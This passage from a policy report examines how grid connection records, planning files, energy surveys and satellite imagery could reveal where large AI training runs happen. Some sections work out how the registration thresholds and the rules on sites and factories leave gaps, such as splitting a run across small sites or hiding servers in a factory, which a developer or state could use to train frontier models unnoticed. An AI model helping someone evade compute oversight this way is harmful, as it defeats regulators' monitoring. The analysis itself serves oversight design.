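Brinckman reports that the August thresholds, which include a 50 MW minimum, would capture 68,228 MW, or 86 per cent, of the data-centre load NERC expected by the end of 2027. The register would miss the other 11,274 MW. If the sites it missed were all excluded for drawing less than 50 MW, there must be more than 225 of them. Raising the minimum to 75 MW would have reduced the load captured to 63,960 MW, or 80 per cent.

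The August draft's higher registration threshold is a sensible compromise for an engineer worried about sudden losses of load, because one 30 MW site disconnecting is a minor event and registration costs both sides money. The change is more serious for AI oversight. On newer hardware, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 96 days at a site just under the April draft's 20 MW threshold, but only 39 days at one just under the August draft's 50 MW. The August draft therefore leaves room for a frontier-scale run at an unregistered site to finish in a commercially practical time, whereas such a run would have been slow under the April draft.

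The voltage test excludes additional sites, regardless of their size. A 60 MW data centre supplied at 69 kV met the April criteria but does not meet the August criteria.

NERC also narrowed its definition of a computing site. The April draft covered large loads with even a small amount of computing equipment, while the August draft covers only sites that "primarily" contain it. A factory with a total load of 80 MW could have 10 MW of servers and remain outside the new categories. With newer hardware, those servers could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in under three weeks. Few AI developers are likely to train models in a factory just to stay outside the categories, but a state trying to conceal its training might.

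The largest remaining gap is several small sites working together. The August definition covers buildings at a single location, so the 20 sites of about 6 MW each in Scher and Thiergart's example would all stay off the register. New York's grid operator has proposed a broader rule, though its purpose is to plan the network. According to Holland & Knight, it would define a large load as 50 MW at one site or at sites close together, meaning within two miles and two network nodes of each other and in the same part of the electricity market. This would catch a campus that its owner had divided on paper, but data centres in different cities would still count separately.

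### PJM's registry and the powers FERC refused

PJM started its own Large Load Registry on 12 October 2026. Utilities must report customers that use large amounts of electricity at a single site, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. The registry includes factories as well as data centres. Because utilities do the reporting, PJM does not depend on customers to come forward, but it learns only what the utilities know about them.

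The registry was originally part of a plan to control demand. PJM expected a shortage of power from 2027, and its board decided in July to create a mandatory list of large customers whose electricity it might cut when the system was under stress. New large loads that did not bring enough generating capacity by 1 June 2027 would go onto an interim service (National Law Review, *PJM’s Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers*, 2026). The plan also included a one-off auction for new generating capacity, which FERC dealt with in a separate case.

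On 9 October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan, including the interim service and the "bring your own new capacity" rules. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that the commissioners found the plan for cutting off large loads intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory. PJM could keep a list of large users but could not make them the first to lose power in an emergency. Commissioner David Rosner told reporters that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but that state regulators had to make that rule.

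In this decision, FERC was willing to let PJM collect information under its existing powers but not choose which customers to disconnect, even when the reason was an electricity shortage. Disconnecting a data centre because of the model it was training would be even further from the purposes of these rules.

PJM followed with a broader filing on 16 November. It would define a large load as 50 MW or more at a single location, use the registry to record each site's existing service as a baseline, and require a study for any increase above it. An overseer with access to the registry could then see plans to expand known sites, which often matter more than the original applications.

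The same filing offers new kinds of service to customers that agree to reduce their use of the grid. Holland & Knight reports that these customers would have to show they can reduce their use within five minutes of being instructed to. A first failure would suspend the service for 120 days, and a second would end it. Since customers would choose these services to get power sooner, PJM could gain by contract a small part of the control that FERC had refused to grant it through a general rule. Instructions would still be based on the state of the grid.

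PJM also filed ride-through requirements that refer to the July event by date. It asked for most of the new services to take effect on 16 March 2027.

### Data centres sited with power plants

The connection file is harder to interpret when a data centre takes most of its electricity from a power plant beside it. In December 2025 FERC found that PJM's rules for such arrangements were inadequate and ordered new ones. According to Jones Day's *FERC Issues Anticipated Order On Data Center Co-Location In PJM Region* (2026), FERC defined this type of load as one physically connected to an existing or planned generator, on the generator's side of its connection to the grid.

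FERC required PJM to offer four transmission services. A data centre could take the full existing service, or a temporary one that PJM can interrupt until the network is ready for it. It could also reserve a fixed amount of firm power, take power that PJM may interrupt, or combine these two. Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) quotes FERC's example of a 1,000 MW load beside 900 MW of generation. The load could buy just 100 MW of firm service from the grid, and PJM would plan its network for that amount.

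An analyst who saw only the 100 MW contract would conclude that the site could run about 59,000 H100s at peak, when the true figure would be about 590,000. The contract would be accurate, but it records how much power the site may draw from the network, not how much its computers use.

Mondaq's *FERC Clears The Way For Co-Location* reports that FERC approved PJM's practice of studying co-located loads, which are electricity users sited at a power plant, as changes to the plant's own connection. An overseer would therefore have to search the records of generators as well as those of electricity users. The name on the transmission contract may not identify the electricity user, because each co-located load must have an "Eligible Customer", a party entitled to buy transmission service, which pays the grid charges on its behalf.

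Some of these projects may also have less documentation on file. In April 2026 FERC accepted rules that let a generator serving a co-located load leave the study process early if it needs no network upgrades or further studies. The generator can also use spare capacity at an existing connection, according to National Law Review's *FERC Provides Further Guidance on Co-Located Load Interconnection* (2026).

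A change to PJM's accounting would, however, give it a reason to find out how much power sites with their own generators really consume. These customers have been able to subtract their generators' output from their consumption when PJM calculates their use of the network. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) reports that FERC set a 50 MW threshold for this practice and largely upheld it in June 2026, with an exemption for some plants that also supply industrial heat. Under PJM's November filing, a customer could subtract no more than 50 MW, so a site with 900 MW of its own generation could no longer be recorded as using almost nothing. The rule is meant to ensure that large customers pay for the network they rely on as backup.

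A data centre with its own power plant and no grid connection may have no connection file.

### Who may decide in the United States

US law divides authority over a data centre's electricity supply. Under the Federal Power Act, FERC approves the rates and terms of interstate transmission. States and local regulators decide where facilities may be built, on what terms customers buy electricity and how much each group of customers pays.

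On 18 June 2026 FERC asked six regional grid operators to defend their rules for large loads or propose better ones. In the order to PJM, it claimed exclusive authority over how transmission providers study service for large loads, including whether the network needs new equipment. Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) explains that FERC declined to settle how far its jurisdiction extends over other aspects of connecting these loads. Four months later FERC rejected PJM's disconnection plan, showing one place where the commissioners thought federal authority ended.

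FERC can therefore do more to standardise information than to control sites. It can require similar application and study procedures in each region and, through NERC, make data centres register. A national rule denying electricity to unregistered training runs would probably need new legislation or the cooperation of many state regulators.

FERC also chose not to write uniform national connection rules. The six operators proposed different procedures and services, and Holland & Knight sees no national system emerging from them. An overseer would have to reconcile several definitions of a large load before combining the records to total the megawatts.

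### Texas and Great Britain

Texas was not among the six regions, because most of its grid lies outside FERC's authority over transmission rates. The state set its own threshold of 75 MW. Its utility regulator approved the figure for ERCOT in May 2025, and Senate Bill 6 made it law from 20 June. The threshold applies at any voltage and to factories as well as data centres.

| Rule | Threshold | Loads covered | Status |
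|---|---|---|---|
| NERC, April 2026 draft | 20 MW and 60 kV | Loads with more than 1 MW of computing | Replaced in August |
| NERC, August 2026 draft | 50 MW and 100 kV | Sites that mainly house computing equipment | Passed in October; NERC filed its proposal with FERC in November |
| PJM, November 2026 filing | 50 MW at one location | Any large load | Proposed |
| New York grid operator | 50 MW at one site or close together | Commercial and industrial loads | Proposed |
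| Texas | 75 MW | Any large load | In force |

NERC's standards apply in Texas, so a 60 MW data centre there could have to register with NERC even though it falls below the state's 75 MW threshold for a large load. On newer hardware, a site just under that threshold could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 26 days.

Texas Senate Bill 6 requires developers to disclose parallel applications for grid connections, which helps identify duplicates in the queue. It also requires proof that they control the land, which makes it harder to apply for a site they have no right to use. But the disclosure rule covers only applications within Texas, so a company that has requested power for the same project in Texas, Ohio and Virginia could comply and still appear in three queues.

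Texas also moved earlier than NERC on ride-through. ERCOT was already introducing mandatory requirements for large computational loads in September 2026, according to *Unpacking Texas' New Grid Reliability Rules For Data Centers* (Bell, 2026). A NERC working group has recommended ERCOT's voltage requirements, with modifications, as the basis for a national standard. NERC left ride-through out of its first package and expects to deal with it in 2027.

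Great Britain does not have the American division between federal and state regulators, so a single approach to large loads is easier to achieve. Its queue clearly shows the problem of speculative demand. The 50 GW or more that data-centre developers want by 2030 is about 17 times the capacity that existed in 2025. Building even a tenth of it would almost triple British data-centre capacity.

Ofgem and NESO may screen connection requests by requiring evidence of progress on planning, whereas American rules commonly require financial security. A well-funded speculator can afford a deposit, but a planning application needs a design for a particular piece of land, and the neighbours can read it. Requiring planning evidence would also link two official records that are otherwise kept in separate offices. An overseer could compare the megawatts in the connection file with the buildings, cooling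 equipment and generators in the planning file and ask about any differences.

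## What planning, environmental and energy-reporting records show

A planning file is the set of drawings, reports and letters that a planning authority collects while it decides whether someone may build. Most of it is open to the public, unlike most of a grid connection file.

### What a planning file contains

Requirements differ from place to place, but an application for a large data centre usually includes several documents that help an outsider estimate its size:

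- The site plan shows the position of the halls, substation, generator yard and fuel tanks.
- Floor plans and elevations give the area and height of each building.
- The noise report lists chillers, fans and generators, because consultants model each machine as a source of sound.
- An energy or utilities statement may give the expected power and the point where the site will join the grid.
- For the biggest projects, an environmental assessment covers energy, water and carbon emissions.

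The noise report can help show how much computing equipment a site can support. Suppose it lists 60 chillers, including ten spares, and each can remove 2 MW of heat. The other 50 can remove 100 MW. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the computing equipment cannot draw much more than 100 MW for long. Using Epoch AI's figures for overhead, an H100 with its share of the server and network draws about 1.2 kW at peak, so the chillers could support about 82,000 of them.

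That figure is again an upper limit, and the noise report doesn't show whether the computers will use AI chips. Plans for liquid cooling are a better clue, since the densest racks of AI chips need it, but scientific supercomputers use it too.

Early talks between a developer and planning officers are often private, and the public usually sees the documents only once the authority has accepted the application as complete. *Planning, AI and cyber rule changes bring new risks* (2026), a review of British and EU rules by the law firm Osborne Clarke, cites a finding that UK data centres take about 18 months on average to get planning consent. Construction follows consent, so an overseer who checks the planning registers should know about an ordinary project well before its chips arrive.

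Lawsuits give applicants a reason to report environmental figures accurately. Campaigners challenged the approval of a very large data centre at Iver in Buckinghamshire, and the law firm Osborne Clarke concludes from the case that developers must assess energy, water and carbon correctly. An applicant that understates its power use to reduce local opposition could lose its planning permission in court.

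### An application in Hertfordshire

In January 2025 Hertsmere Borough Council granted outline planning permission for a data-centre campus near South Mimms, north of London. The applicant, a project company called DC01UK, promoted the scheme as a site for cloud computing and AI. The plans covered about 85 acres and about 2 million square feet of buildings. Outline permission approves a development in principle and sets its main limits, and the developer applies for approval of the details later.

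Equinix, a colocation company, took over the project later in 2025 and announced a campus of more than 250 MW.

| Question | What the public could learn | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The boundary of the site | – |
| Size | The approximate floor area | How much of it the owner will build, and when |
| Chips | Room for about 147,000 H100s at peak, if the site draws 250 MW | The number and type of chips |
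| User | DC01UK, then Equinix | The customers that will rent the halls |
| Purpose | A data centre for cloud and AI | Whether anyone will train a model there |

Planning permission in England normally applies to the land rather than the applicant, so a new owner can take over a permitted project without asking the council. The planning record may still show the original applicant's name. Switching the computers from web hosting to AI training would not normally need permission either, because the building remains a data centre.

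### Local hearings, national consent and no hearing at all

In the United States, zoning rules divide land into districts and list what owners may build in each. Some uses need a special permit, which elected or appointed officials can refuse after a public hearing. Others are allowed "by right," which means staff must approve any design that meets the written standards, without a public hearing.

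Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest concentration of data centres, let developers build them by right in many areas until March 2025, when its supervisors voted to require hearings for new projects. In Texas, counties generally have no power to zone land outside city limits, so a large campus there may need no zoning decision.

A by-right project still produces records, because staff check a site plan and inspectors issue building permits. The overseer mainly loses the record of a contested hearing, where someone is likely to ask who will use the building. The authority also loses a point of control, since it cannot refuse a by-right project that meets the standards.

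Until January 2026, data centre developers in England could apply only to the local planning authority. Osborne Clarke explains that those with large enough schemes can now ask for them to be treated as nationally significant infrastructure, in which case a government minister decides. The government has yet to define "large enough" but is expected to do so in a national policy statement.

The national route would suit an overseer better in some ways. One body, the Planning Inspectorate, receives the applications, and developers must consult the public before they apply. If the project includes a power station, the same process can cover it, so one file would describe both the data centre and its on-site generation. The first data centre proposed under this route, a £2 billion scheme at Wapseys Wood in Buckinghamshire, may run on gas.

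Britain also has AI Growth Zones, where the government promises faster planning and grid connections. It has designated zones in Oxfordshire, the North East, North and South Wales, and Scotland. Applicants must show that their site will have access to 500 MW by 2030, enough to run about 294,000 H100s at peak power. The zones are unusual among planning records because the government has said that the computing is meant for AI and has given a figure in megawatts.

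The condition is hard to meet because, according to Osborne Clarke, developers need the status to get the power but also need the power to get the status. An ambitious figure in an application may therefore be what the developer hopes to obtain. Designation also applies to a whole zone, so it does not show what any one customer will do there.

### Air and water permits

UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources* lists the records behind a public tracker of US and Irish data centres. The tracker's main sources for Virginia and California include air permits and generator inventories.

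If a permit covers 48 generators of 2.5 MW each, they could together supply 120 MW. If a sixth of them are spares, the operator expects to need about 100 MW in a power cut, enough to run about 59,000 H100s, including cooling and other overheads. This estimate assumes the operator wants to keep everything running. A company that trains models might instead save its progress regularly and accept an interruption. It could then buy fewer generators, and an estimate based on its permit would be too low.

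In California, a large set of backup generators can count as a power plant. If their combined capacity exceeds 50 MW, the state's Energy Commission reviews them. The commission's public dockets, which UnGovr's tracker also uses, often contain more information than an ordinary air permit.

Air permits are most useful where grid records are weakest. A data centre that runs on its own gas turbines may have a small grid contract or none, but the turbines need permission to emit pollution. Permit records will still miss operators that don't apply. xAI ran 20 turbines in Memphis without permits, according to *We Can’t Manage What We Can’t Measure*, published by the US advocacy group ARI.

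Water records are a much weaker guide to how much computing a site can do. A site that cools by evaporation needs a lot of water, while one with sealed cooling loops may need very little for the same number of chips. Collins notes in *The Data Center Industry Needs Its Own FracFocus-Style Transparency Initiative* that engineers can eliminate a data centre's need for water but not its need for power. High water use therefore suggests a large site, but low water use doesn't rule one out.

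### Project companies and non-disclosure agreements

Planning applications are often filed in the name of a company created for the project. In 2024 the utility Entergy asked Louisiana's regulator to approve new gas plants for a very large data centre. Entergy's customer was Laidley LLC, a subsidiary of Meta. County land records also identify only the owner on the deed, not the parent company or a future tenant. UnGovr's tracker supplements the official files with press reports and operators' own fact pages.

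Local officials may know details of a project that they cannot disclose, because developers commonly ask them to sign non-disclosure agreements before discussing it. Officials in Pima County, Arizona, signed such agreements for a proposal known as Project Blue. In July 2025, after the county's supervisors had approved the sale of the land, the news site Arizona Luminaria used a county memo to identify Amazon's cloud business as the intended user.

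Developers have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. Landowners raise their prices when they learn that a rich technology company is buying, and rivals could work out where a company plans to expand. Operators also worry about the physical security of their sites. Collins adds that a company fears giving its competitors an advantage if it alone discloses, a problem that would shrink if everyone disclosed.

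The argument about land prices no longer applies once the sale is complete. The argument about rivals applies for longer, because they can benefit from knowing when a company will have another 100 MW. Neither is a strong reason to withhold the user's name from a regulator that keeps it confidential.

### The Texas audit

A government can ask developers directly who is behind their projects, and Texas did so in 2026. Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals for new large data centres that would connect to the ERCOT grid until state regulators had audited the proposals. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) describes a survey of more than 250 questions sent to 247 projects requesting at least 75 MW and 214 requesting between 25 and 75 MW.

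One of the nine sections covers ownership and controlling interests, which a project company hides. Others cover the reasons for the development, financial help, on-site power, cooling and water. No section title mentions chips or AI training. Ed Hirs, an energy economist at the University of Houston, expected developers to find the questions about finances and ownership "very, very intrusive".

By 3 December, 95 per cent of the projects had responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), even though regulators had not announced a fixed penalty for silence. Data-centre developers had failed to respond to an earlier state survey about water. The pause on approvals probably explains much of the difference, because a company waiting for power had little reason to annoy the body that could provide it.

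ERCOT had promised to keep individual answers confidential, then asked developers to let it publish their energy and water use, noise levels and coordinates. Only six of the more than 400 projects were willing. ERCOT thought the request for exact locations was part of the reason and offered to publish the county instead, but it refused to let companies choose which other answers to release. It planned to publish the volunteers' responses in January 2027 without naming the projects that declined.

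Nearly every developer therefore gave Texas information that almost none would publish. This is encouraging for an overseer with legal access to the answers, but not for outside researchers. The survey also describes planned projects, many of which will never be built. By late July 2026, large users had requested 474 GW from the Texas grid, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90 per cent of the requests came from data centres.

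### Annual energy reports in Europe

Planning files and environmental applications describe a site before it opens. Energy reports are usually annual and record how much energy the site used, so they can show whether a building with permission for 250 MW is running at full power or is half empty.

The EU has the most developed energy-reporting scheme. Under Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must report each year to a European database, with special provisions for shared sites. It takes only about 400 H100s to reach this threshold, which excludes power for cooling. Operators report the site's location, owner and operator, floor area, installed IT power, total and IT energy use, water use, waste heat, data traffic, and server and storage capacity. The list does not include the number of AI chips or the purpose of the computing.

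A site's annual energy use limits how much training it could have done. At the earlier figure of about 9 GWh per 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s, a site that consumed 20 GWh in a year could have done at most about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 4.3 × 10²⁵ on newer hardware. Even allowing for better utilisation, an inspector could rule out the site as the location of a single 10²⁶ FLOP run at ordinary 16-bit precision. A site that consumed 500 GWh would need a closer look.

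The regulation treats figures for individual sites as confidential and provides for publishing only national and EU totals. The Commission's first technical report on the scheme, in 2025, found that only about a third of the data centres expected to report had done so. An overseer therefore could not treat a site's absence from the database as evidence that the site does not exist.

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 went further, setting a threshold of 300 kW and creating a national register that also supplies the European database. The Commission planned to build on the reports with an EU-wide rating scheme for data centres from August 2027. According to Osborne Clarke, the Commission put the package on hold after the industry objected that it would harm European competitiveness.

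### The American survey that began with cryptocurrency

The United States has had no equivalent. Utilities report their sales to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, but only for broad customer groups such as residential, commercial and industrial. Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* describes how a Harvard-led team tried to fill this gap. The researchers catalogued 403 of the largest US data centres and estimated that they consume 82 terawatt-hours a year, about 2 per cent of US electricity.

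Such methods can miss much of the electricity that data centres use. The team estimated that its 142 sites in Virginia accounted for about 15 per cent of the state's electricity sales, while Dominion said data centres accounted for 28 per cent of its Virginia subsidiary's sales in the previous year. The two figures cover different territories and dates, and the study included only very large sites that the researchers could verify. The gap is still wide enough that a count from the operators would be valuable.

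EIA's first attempt at a mandatory count of computing loads failed within weeks. Early in 2024 it ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use, under an emergency procedure that skipped the normal public consultation. *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* (Rowe, 2024) puts the number of companies at 82. On 22 February the mining company Riot Platforms and a trade group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued. According to Baker McKenzie's *To end a lawsuit, Department of Energy agrees to halt its survey* (2024), they objected to "invasive government data collection" and said the urgency was invented.

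A judge delayed the deadline, and the government settled the case on 1 March. Fortune's *Department of Energy drops emergency survey of Bitcoin miners after legal backlash* (2024) reports that the government withdrew the survey. EIA promised to destroy any answers it had received, according to Data Center Dynamics' *US DOE cancels plan to survey crypto miners electricity use, deletes data*. A new survey under the ordinary procedure would need 60 days of public comment and could take more than a year.

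The dispute was over procedure and ended in a settlement, so no court ruled that EIA lacked the power to survey miners. The case still shows how quickly a small industry can stop a survey when an agency takes a shortcut, and the companies that train frontier models have far more money for lawyers than miners do.

In March 2026, EIA began voluntary pilot studies of data centres in Texas, Washington state, and northern Virginia and Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies that operate them. EIA (2026) listed the topics as energy sources, electricity use, site characteristics, server measurements and cooling. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) criticised the pilots because companies could refuse to take part and participants had to report on only one site. In his reply to Warren and Senator Josh Hawley, the head of EIA called the pilots a necessary step towards a compulsory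 national survey.

### Form EIA-872

EIA proposed the national survey on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that Form EIA-872 would go to every US data centre designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year, each taking nearly nine hours. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the first survey would follow in 2027, covering the previous year. EIA has not published the questions and did not state in the notice whether companies would have to answer.

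The low threshold would close several of the gaps in NERC's register. A site with 1 MW of IT power can run about 820 H100s at peak power, which would need almost a year to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. With newer hardware, the site would need about four and a half months for that run and nearly four years for one of 10²⁶ FLOP. Nearly any site that could complete a frontier-scale run alone in a practical time would therefore receive the form. So would each of the 20 sites of about 6 MW in Scher and Thiergart's example, which NERC's 50 MW threshold leaves out.

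The definition is also broad. EIA's pilots covered whole buildings, and "delineated portions" of buildings, that mainly house servers. If the final form keeps this wording, a factory with 10 MW of servers in a separate hall would have to report the hall. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also count, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the proposal.

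Of all the American records, EIA's survey may come closest to a complete list of sites, but it may also be the hardest to use for oversight. EIA would collect the answers under a 2018 confidentiality law for federal statistics and publish only totals. The law restricts the data to statistical purposes, and officials who disclose a company's answers can face criminal penalties, so an AI regulator could not simply ask EIA for those answers. Confidentiality helps EIA get honest replies, and companies would have reason to be less frank if their answers could start an investigation.

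### A new federal law and several bills

Utilities' reports will provide a second federal source. The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a large law on energy permits, by 62 votes to 33 in November 2026. The act would require utilities to report the electricity they sell to data centres separately, according to a fact sheet cited in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). President Trump signed the act on 3 December (Libnanews, *Trump signe la réforme énergétique*). According to 商傳媒, EIA must change its existing Form 861, the annual report on utilities' sales, to include computing sites.

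EIA already publishes Form 861 data for each utility. If it does the same for the new category, the figure for a small rural utility with one data centre would be close to that site's consumption, while in northern Virginia it would be the total for scores of buildings. The meter also doesn't record electricity generated on site. The act's rules on who pays for the grid define data centres to include cryptocurrency mines but not computers that only support a factory. If EIA adopts that definition for the form, the 10 MW hall might again be missing from the data-centre figures.

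Other proposals would publish figures for individual sites. Of these, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026 deals most directly with AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the bill would require operators of AI facilities above 50 MW to report their environmental effects to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year. The EPA would post the reports, except for confidential business information. A connected group of buildings would count as one facility. The requirement applies only to sites with equipment for training or running AI, so filing a report would confirm that a site was used for AI. The EPA could fine an operator whose report was six months late, but the bill gives no amount.

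The Clean Cloud Act, proposed in 2025, has a far lower threshold of 100 kW and would cover both data centres and cryptocurrency mines. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

State proposals often call for a clearinghouse, a public website that collects information on every data centre in the state. AI Now Institute's *Clearinghouse*, part of a policy guide from a research group critical of the technology industry, cites a California bill, AB 1577, as a strong example. The bill would require monthly reports of energy use, water use, waste heat and on-site generation as a condition of permits. Monthly figures would improve AI oversight. If a site did little else, they would show its consumption rise and fall with a 90-day training run, which an annual total can hide.

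| Scheme | Smallest site covered | Figures for individual sites | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | 500 kW of IT power | Confidential | In force |
| Form EIA-872 | 1 MW of IT power | Confidential | Open for comment until 26 January 2027 |
| Texas audit | 25 MW requested | Public only with the developer's consent | Due for completion on 10 December |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act | Above 50 MW | Public, except for business secrets | Bill |
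| Clean Cloud Act | Above 100 kW | – | Bill |

Collins would rather begin with voluntary disclosure, modelled on FracFocus, a website where oil and gas companies list the chemicals they use in fracking. FracFocus started in 2011 with 37 companies and now has more than 1,600, although some joined only because state regulators pushed them to. A version for data centres would publish each site's monthly electricity and water use, but not chip counts, customers' identities or the nature of the computing.

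ARI wants Congress to make reporting compulsory and to require that electricity used by IT equipment be listed separately from that used by cooling, backup systems and lighting. It says utilities can measure a site's total load but not how it is divided among these uses. With the breakdown, analysts converting megawatts to chips would no longer need one of their assumptions, that cooling and electrical losses add 40 per cent.

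## What satellite and aerial observation shows

The records described so far depend on forms that companies or utilities fill in. Satellite and aerial photographs do not need anyone's cooperation, and researchers outside government can buy them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives prices from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images in which each pixel covers a ten-metre square. These show cleared land and large roofs, but identifying equipment requires pixels of 50 centimetres or less.

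### Finding a site

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers dataset, which opened in November 2025, is one of the few such efforts with a public method. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers usually start with a company announcement, a news report, another organisation's database or a social media post. They then look for the site in satellite images.

Researchers learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. They knew that some were in Madison County, so they looked through images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. The researchers also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre nearby.

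From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory, so the researchers look for three kinds of equipment together:

- cooling units, which usually stand around the building or on its roof and have fans on top;
- backup generators, which are plain rectangular boxes in rows beside the building;
- a substation, which in the United States is usually an open concrete yard with transformers and cables.

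A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Once the researchers have the location, they go back to the planning and environmental files. The air permit application for the first two buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, even includes blueprints. Epoch AI checks generator figures against other evidence, because the largest AI data centres increasingly have backup capacity well below their peak load.

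### From fans to megawatts

The researchers cannot photograph the chips, but they can count the machines that remove the chips' heat. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it occupies. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

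*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*site power = IT power × peak PUE*

IT power is the power of the computing equipment alone. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

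For one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the model's estimate of cooling capacity closely matches the figure in a permit document. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW. The permit document lists the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Most estimates are less exact. A cooling unit's real capacity can be half or double the predicted figure, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it could compare the model with another estimate, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's results were 77 to 118 per cent of the reference value. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. However, it tuned the model using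 the same reference data, so the model may be less accurate at new sites.

Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for one building. They then realised that a building of that size could not use that much power.

The final step, from megawatts to chips, relies least on the images. If Epoch AI has no direct information about the chips, it infers their type from the owner and the opening date. It assumes, for instance, that a Microsoft data centre operating by the second quarter of 2025 contains Nvidia B200s. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that analysts can learn little from images about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption.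 Epoch AI's later comparisons weaken that objection for power capacity, but the type of chip is still mostly inferred.

### Eight buildings in Abilene

Stargate Abilene is a good test of satellite and aerial observation because companies have published enough about the site to check what the images show. Crusoe develops the site, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives a dated history, which the table summarizes.

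| Date | Evidence | Estimated IT power in operation |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Land clearing begins for buildings 1 and 2 | 0 MW |
| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 looks finished, and Crusoe announces four days later that the first phase is live | 103 MW |
| 24 December 2025 | A state filing gives this as the completion date for building 2, and a January image is consistent with it | 206 MW |
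| 23 May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March, but Oracle's statement in April implied they were not yet running | 412 MW |
| 10 September 2026 | Oracle tells investors that it has delivered six of the eight buildings | 618 MW |
| 1 November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 should be ready if they keep pace with building 3 | 824 MW |

Estimates of each building's total power, including cooling, range from 139 to 190 MW. They come from six sources, among them the cooling model, a calculation from the number of chips, and direct reports of capacity. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW per building, or about 1,180 MW for eight buildings, within a range of 1,110 to 1,520 MW.

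This uncertainty makes little difference to whether the site could train a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates the site's computing power at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent utilisation, the site would complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. If the estimate were wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the run would take between two and four days.

The same proportional error is a problem near a legal threshold. A site that an analyst estimates at 45 MW might be anywhere from 32 to 63 MW. The estimate would give NERC a reason to ask about the site, but it could not show whether the owner should have registered it under NERC's proposed 50 MW rule.

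The buildings' opening dates are less certain than their power capacities. Epoch AI estimates that buildings 3 and 4 were running by 23 May 2026, but *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by Cleanview, which also tracks data centres by satellite, reports that they were still offline in June. For buildings 7 and 8, Epoch AI had no satellite image later than July and extrapolated the opening dates from building 3's progress. An error of a few weeks hardly matters for forecasting electricity demand, but it could matter a great deal to someone trying to establish where a developer trained a particular model.

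Abilene needs 1,180 MW at peak for 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.15 kW each, compared with the 0.67 kW used in the earlier calculations for newer hardware. The lower figure assumed a round gigawatt for xAI's Colossus 2, but one version of Epoch AI's summary page gives that site an IT power, excluding cooling, of 1,246 MW for 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Another version gives 946 MW for 1.112 million, which is nearly the same ratio.

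At 1.15 kW, a 50 MW site would need about 67 days instead of 39 for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and a 20 MW site would need about 166 days instead of 96. NERC's higher threshold therefore leaves a smaller gap than under the earlier figures, but 67 days is still a practical length for a training run.

### Checking announcements against construction

Satellites photograph the same place repeatedly, so their images are well suited to checking a company's claims about progress. The Federation of American Scientists did this for a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced the project on 15 October 2024. It planned 20 halls of 5 MW each and expected them to be operational by the third quarter of 2025. Khazna said it had broken ground, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement does show disturbed ground and the outline of the site.

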